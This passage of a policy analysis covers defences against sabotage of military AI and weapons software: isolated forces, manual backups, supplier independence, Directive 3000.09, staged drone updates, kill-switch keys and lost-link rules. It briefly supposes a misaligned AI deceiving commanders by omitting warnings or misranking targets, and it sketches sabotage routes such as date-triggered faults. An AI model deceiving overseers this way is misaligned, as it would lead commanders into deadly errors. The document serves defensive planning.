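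But human and AI sabotage use the same routes, so the likelihood of one is a poor reason to neglect the other. Each new AI ability also makes human sabotage cheaper. At the median cost in the Zero Energy test, 500 attempts would cost about $84,000. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says such progress changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. An AI acting without a human sponsor would add another problem, because the usual defences against spies and traitors include background checks and the threat of prison, which don't affect a model.

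Even if these obstacles kept an AI from controlling any weapons, it could still do harm by misleading the people who command them. It would only need a role in handling the information those commanders rely on, and armed forces are already giving AI that role. It could leave a warning out of a summary, rank a doubtful target too highly or describe an exercise as preparation for an attack. The officers would then give the order themselves, through the proper channels, and their crews would supply the fuel and ammunition. The strike on the school in Minab showed that wrong information alone can lead a working chain of command to make a terrible mistake.

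A model would need only modest ability to mislead commanders through its summaries, since models already write convincing ones. Hiding the deception is harder, because commanders usually have other sources and may notice a contradiction. Independent radar and satellite stations exposed the false alarm of June 1980. If one model had summarised all their reports, it might have repeated the error from one source when summarising another.

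## Rules for isolation, fallback and human authority

No military can inspect every model it installs or keep every intruder out, so some weapons will eventually run software that their commanders would have rejected if they had known what was in it. Rules can limit how many weapons are affected and give commanders another way to reach those weapons. Some of these rules are already official policy, at least on paper, and analysts have proposed others.

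### A small force cut off from the rest

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) proposes that the military start by giving up on protecting everything equally. The report presents the results of an 18-month study by outside experts who advise the defence secretary. In exercises, small red teams using attack tools from the internet had disrupted the opposing troops so badly that organisers typically had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack.

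The board sorted attackers by ability. The weakest can only exploit known flaws, while better-funded ones find new ones. The strongest spend years and billions of dollars creating flaws, for example by tampering with parts before delivery. The board placed only a few countries in this group, including the United States, China and Russia. It concluded that protecting all US forces against such attackers was neither feasible nor affordable.

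The board recommended protecting nuclear forces first, and found that nobody had assessed most of them from end to end against the strongest attackers. The Pentagon would then separate a small part of its conventional forces from the rest. For example, the board suggested choosing 20 aircraft by tail number from a fleet of hundreds. These aircraft would have no other missions and would stay off the ordinary networks, with their own command links and simplified operating systems held in reserve for war. Other forces would only have to meet minimum security standards, and old systems that are hard to patch would be kept behind firewalls.

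In an ordinary war, the separated aircraft would be slightly less capable than the others because they would lack the data the others share. After a successful cyberattack on the main force, they would be far more capable, and the president would have an option other than nuclear weapons.

The board also proposed measuring whether an order would reach these forces, whether they would survive until launch, and whether their weapons would reach the target. If, for example, each step had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so a commander with 20 aircraft should expect about 15 to succeed.

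Vincent Manzo, an analyst at CSIS, examined the plan in *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (The National Interest, 2013). He pointed out that a reserve force leaves fewer weapons for the more frequent wars against enemies without advanced cyber weapons. He also doubted that an enemy could disable US forces in a single attack. The attacker would have to plant code long before a war and keep it working for months or years, while the defenders might find it or replace the system it was in. But Manzo thought the plan could be a sensible precaution, because a government that trusted some of its forces would feel less pressure in a crisis to use the others before it lost them.

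Later events have weakened Manzo's doubt but not removed it. Several tools for spying on air-gapped networks went unnoticed for years, and AI has made new flaws much easier to find, so many more attackers now have the abilities of the board's middle group. Nobody has shown that an enemy could trigger hidden code throughout a large military at the right moment, but the case for keeping a small separate force as a safeguard now looks stronger than it did in 2013.

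But the board was thinking of human enemies. A misaligned AI model could come from an authorised supplier, and the 20 aircraft would be safe from it only if nobody installed it on them or used it to write their software.

### Designing for failure

In a 2014 report on American dependence on computers, Richard Danzig, who was President Clinton's secretary of the Navy, argued for accepting some loss of performance across a wider range of systems. He recommended limiting the most important systems to essential functions and adding backups that are not digital, such as an analogue device or a step that a person must carry out. For example, malware that controls a missile's computer cannot close a mechanical switch in the firing circuit if a crew member has to close it by hand.

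A manual backup suits decisions that are slow and hard to reverse, like arming a long-range missile. It suits a warship's defences less well, because the crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Crews also need to practise using the backup regularly, because they will not learn to plot a target by hand during an attack.

Danzig's later report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), he expected new military technologies to cause accidents, unforeseen interactions and openings for sabotage, and predicted that the United States would sometimes "lose control of what it creates". Deterrence would not prevent accidents, since nobody intends them. He therefore wanted designers to plan for recovery from the start, because regaining control is extremely expensive once a military depends on a technology.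 He also urged rival countries to agree on ways of reporting accidents and on joint contingency plans.

Danzig judged that keeping "humans in the loop" was "of little and declining benefit". People approved the Minab strike, which supports his view. But in June 1980 officers stopped a false nuclear alarm because they had independent sensors to check it against and a few minutes to do so. A rule that only requires a person to approve each attack guarantees neither independent evidence nor time to check it. The rule would do more good if it also required a second source of evidence and limited how many targets one officer may approve in an hour.

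By 2025 Danzig was more concerned with speed. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* he said AI automates both attacking and defending software, and that whoever moves first gains a "significant but perishable" advantage. He wanted the Pentagon to use AI to repair its software before enemies could attack it. This fits his earlier advice, because a stripped-down system has less code to repair.

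### Suppliers that a military can replace

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted a proposal aimed specifically at AI suppliers. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define "decision sovereignty" as a state's control over six things:

- which actions a model's output may inform
- which model handles each task
- which version is running, and when it changes
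- what the system refuses to do or passes to a senior officer
- the records of what the system did
- final approval of any action

In one design, commercial models only analyse information, and none of their outputs can start an attack by itself. State-owned software sits between the models and the officers who use them. It converts every model's output into a common format, so the military can replace one model without rebuilding everything that depends on it. It also records which model version produced each answer and lets officials return to an earlier version.

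Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Ukraine's interceptor drones would have failed this test in October 2026, but the drones Ukraine sent against Russian refineries would have passed because they didn't use Starlink. Wei and Shu acknowledge that a system that stops when its model becomes unavailable may be safer than one that continues without checks, but it is of little use in a war unless a replacement is ready.

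Nobody has tested the design, and the paper leaves degraded communications to future research. It also does not disclose the details of the proprietary framework on which the design is based. A contractor would probably write the state-owned software, which would be a shared component, so one fault in it could affect the output of every model. An officer could still receive a false but convincing summary in the correct format. Giving the same evidence to two suppliers' models and flagging their disagreements would catch some of these errors, but not those that both models had learned from the same training data.

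Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups also calls for several independent suppliers, but to limit how much of a military could share one developer's hidden flaw or loyalty. A military could have contracts with eight companies and still run the same model in every unit, so a flaw in that model would affect all its forces. To prevent this, different units would have to use different models at the same time, which would make training and sharing data harder.

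In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. They must also make it quicker to bring in models from several vendors.

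*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes contract termination as the backstop for this ban on kill switches. Termination is a weak backstop in battle because it punishes a company that has disabled a system but does not restore the system. The "other means" could be much stronger, for instance if the government ran each model on its own computers and held the keys needed to sign updates. The policy does not protect allies, because the US government could still approve changes to their systems.

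### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on weapons that can act by themselves. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both types must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every attack.

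Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Certain defensive weapons are exempt, such as a supervised system that protects a ship from incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

The directive's definition of failure covers most ways of losing control, including coding errors, lost communications, jamming and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching off the weapon's functions. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, and an algorithm that differs substantially from the approved one needs a new senior review. The directive calls for an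 acceptable level of risk rather than the lowest possible, which it notes would mean never engaging targets.

Before a weapon enters service, the officials must also verify that its developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A fast update route is therefore a safety requirement, but a saboteur would also want to use it. The directive requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, but does not specify who may hold the signing keys or whether a supplier can send an update without the user's consent.

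It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so neither an AI hacking agent nor a platform such as Maven would normally need the senior review it requires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This would help with cases like Minab, where the mistake entered the process long before anyone launched a missile. But so much software contributes to a strike that reviewers would need a narrow definition to avoid being overwhelmed.

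Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. If the difference is a software setting, whoever controls that setting can remove the operator from the decision. A physical lock, or an interface with no channel for selecting targets, would be harder to change remotely.

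The June memorandum ordered a new version of the directive by 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon must then review it every year. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy.

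Congress may set its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel approved some in the summer, but both chambers would have to pass them for them to become law.

### An update for 1,000 drones

The directive requires tests after a change but does not specify how to distribute the new software. Suppose a military has 1,000 drones of one type, and an update contains a harmful fault. The military could send the update to every drone at once, or to 5 percent of them first and the rest after 72 hours. It could also divide the fleet equally among four independent versions of the software, so that a faulty update to one version reaches only 250 drones. The table shows how many drones would receive the fault in each case.

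| Method | Fault appears within 72 hours | Fault waits for a later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All drones at once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 drones first, the rest after 72 hours | 50 | 1,000 |
| Four versions, each updated all at once | 250 | 250 |
| Four versions, each tried on about 13 drones first | about 13 | 250 |

Even an accidental fault may not appear during the trial. Suppose it occurs at random, on average once in 1,000 flying hours, and each drone flies two hours a day. The 50 trial drones fly 300 hours in three days, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

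1 − e^(−300/1,000) ≈ 0.26, or 26 percent.

Once all 1,000 drones have the update, they fly 2,000 hours a day and the fault occurs about twice daily. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it beforehand, the trial drones would need to fly about 3,000 hours, which would take 30 days. A trial with 500 drones would take three days, but half the fleet would then have the fault. A longer trial also delays a good update, and the Patriot's late correction shows how harmful such a delay can be.

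Staging is much less effective against sabotage than against accidental faults. An accidental fault appears under certain conditions, and the trial drones will meet many of the same conditions as the rest of the fleet. A saboteur can choose a condition that the trial is unlikely to include, such as a date months away, so adding flying hours makes little difference. Someone who controls the distribution server could also send a clean file to the trial drones and an altered one to the others. Technicians can prevent this by checking that every drone receives the file that passed the trial. They could also set the clocks forward on a few drones to check for a date trigger, but they cannot test every possible trigger.

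Independent versions limit the damage from any one fault, even when a trial misses it, but they don't reduce the average loss. Suppose each version has a 5 percent chance of a harmful fault in a given year. If all 1,000 drones run the same version, the average loss is 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 drones a year. If four versions run on 250 drones each, the average loss is 4 × 0.05 × 250, which is also 50. The chance that at least one version fails rises to about 19 percent, but the chance that all four fail is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

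The military would therefore have small failures more often but would almost never lose the whole fleet. This is a good tradeoff if a fault only grounds drones, because 750 can still fly. It is less reassuring if the fault makes armed drones attack the wrong targets, since 250 of them could do terrible harm.

The calculation also assumes that the versions are independent. Four companies could use the same open-source component, write code with the same AI model or misread the same requirement. If the military signs all four versions with one key, anyone who steals it could sign malicious software for all four. Separate versions need separate tests, and the developers have to make many corrections four times. Few militaries could afford this for every weapon, so separate versions make most sense for the functions that control whether a weapon fires and whether it stops when ordered.

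### Who holds the off switch

Commanders need a switch that can stop a drone that misbehaves, but anyone who takes control of the switch can also stop drones that are working properly. Removing it would protect the fleet from this attack but leave commanders unable to stop a misbehaving drone themselves. The 2023 directive and the June memorandum suggest a partial answer by together requiring that operators be able to deactivate a weapon and that its supplier be unable to disable it without the government's approval.

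The military must still decide how many drones one key can stop. With a single key for all 1,000, a commander could stop a dangerous fault everywhere within seconds, but a thief with the key could ground the fleet just as fast. If 50 units each held a key for 20 drones, one stolen key would stop only 20, but headquarters would have to reach all 50 units to stop a fault in every drone, and some might be out of contact. A force could give each unit its own key and also keep a fleet-wide key that two officers must approve using, as missile crews do for a launch. An intruder with one person's login, like the one used against KA-SAT, could not then stop the whole fleet.

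The switch should also have very few functions. If it can only disarm the warhead and make the drone land, someone who steals it cannot use it to choose a target. The switch should not depend on the software it is meant to stop, because a compromised program could ignore the command. Engineers can put the switch on a separate circuit or use a proven kernel to protect it from the rest of the software.

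A weapon can also shut down without any signal if its permission to operate expires. A drone with a two-hour flight time might receive permission for three hours before take-off, so that an enemy who captured it could not use it the next day. This works less well for a missile battery that stays on duty for weeks, because it would need regular renewals and an enemy could disarm it by blocking them until its permission ran out. For such a weapon, a switch controlled by the crew is safer than a remote one.

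### When the link fails

Communications can fail for ordinary reasons as well as through sabotage, so militaries plan several ways to pass an order. US units commonly prepare primary, alternate, contingency and emergency links. A unit might switch from satellite internet to a military satellite, then to radio, and finally to a messenger. The Defense Science Board recommended protected satellites, very-low-frequency radio and dedicated fibre-optic cables for the separate force it proposed.

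Backup links help only if they fail for different reasons. Two radios that get their encryption keys from one server, or two satellite services that use the same ground station, may fail at the same time. Planners should trace what each link needs, including power and software, before they count it as a separate backup.

Crews also have to practise with the backups. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015 so that officers could find their position without satellites. In 2011 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered all US military exercises to include realistic cyberattacks. Troops get little practice in fighting through an attack if the exercise restarts without it. But organisers also have other skills to teach, and a headquarters that loses its network on the first morning may learn little else that week. They could let the attack continue for a set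 period, judge whether the troops still complete their mission, and then restore the network for the remaining training.

A drone has no crew aboard to find another link, so its designers have to choose in advance what it will do when it loses contact. Both obvious choices are bad. An enemy can use a jammer to defeat a drone that stops or goes home, but nobody can call off a drone that continues and picks its own targets.

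The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles not select and engage new targets on their own after losing communications. It still let them attack a target that an operator had already selected. The 2023 version omits the sentence that set this rule. CNAS (2023) published a comparison of the two texts by Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive.

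The omission probably changes little on paper. A weapon that chose new targets after losing its link would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous, so it would have to meet the rules for autonomous weapons. But the 2023 text does not forbid an approved autonomous weapon from selecting targets without a link, as long as it stays within the time and area its commander intended. The old sentence also gave engineers a specific behaviour to build and test, which the general rule does not.

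On some Ukrainian attack drones, the pilot chooses a target and software steers the drone through the last stretch, where jamming often breaks the link. At 100 km/h a drone covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so the situation has little time to change after the pilot's decision. If the drone instead flew alone for half an hour, the truck the pilot chose might drive away and a bus might stop in its place. Limiting the time between the human decision and the strike would therefore preserve more human authority than only requiring a person to select the target. The software can still lose the target or lock onto something nearby, so it also needs to be programmed to abort when its confidence in the target is low.

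Much of the conflict between isolation and human control comes from treating all outside links alike. A drone needs a link to its commander throughout a mission but rarely needs one to its supplier while flying. Designers can give the commander several independent links and allow the supplier to connect only when the drone is on the ground. The drone should be able to accept an order without a reply from the supplier's server, and the commander's links should not allow changes to its software. An intruder on one of those links could still send false orders but could not install a program that would remain after the link was secured.

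Ukraine could not isolate its Starshield drones from the provider without also cutting off their pilots, because the pilots' commands travelled through the provider's network. A military in that position needs a second link, either from a different provider or through its own radio relay. Even a slow link can carry an order to abort, though not the video a pilot needs to steer.

Closing the supplier's connection during missions also delays repairs and keeps engineers from seeing faults as they happen. The drone can record data for technicians to collect after it lands, but a one-way attack drone never returns. Its developers would have to learn from test flights or from what it transmits to its own unit. A warship may be at sea for months, which is too long to wait for an update in port. Its crew can open the supplier's connection when the danger is low, load an update that another ship has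 already tried, and then close the connection.
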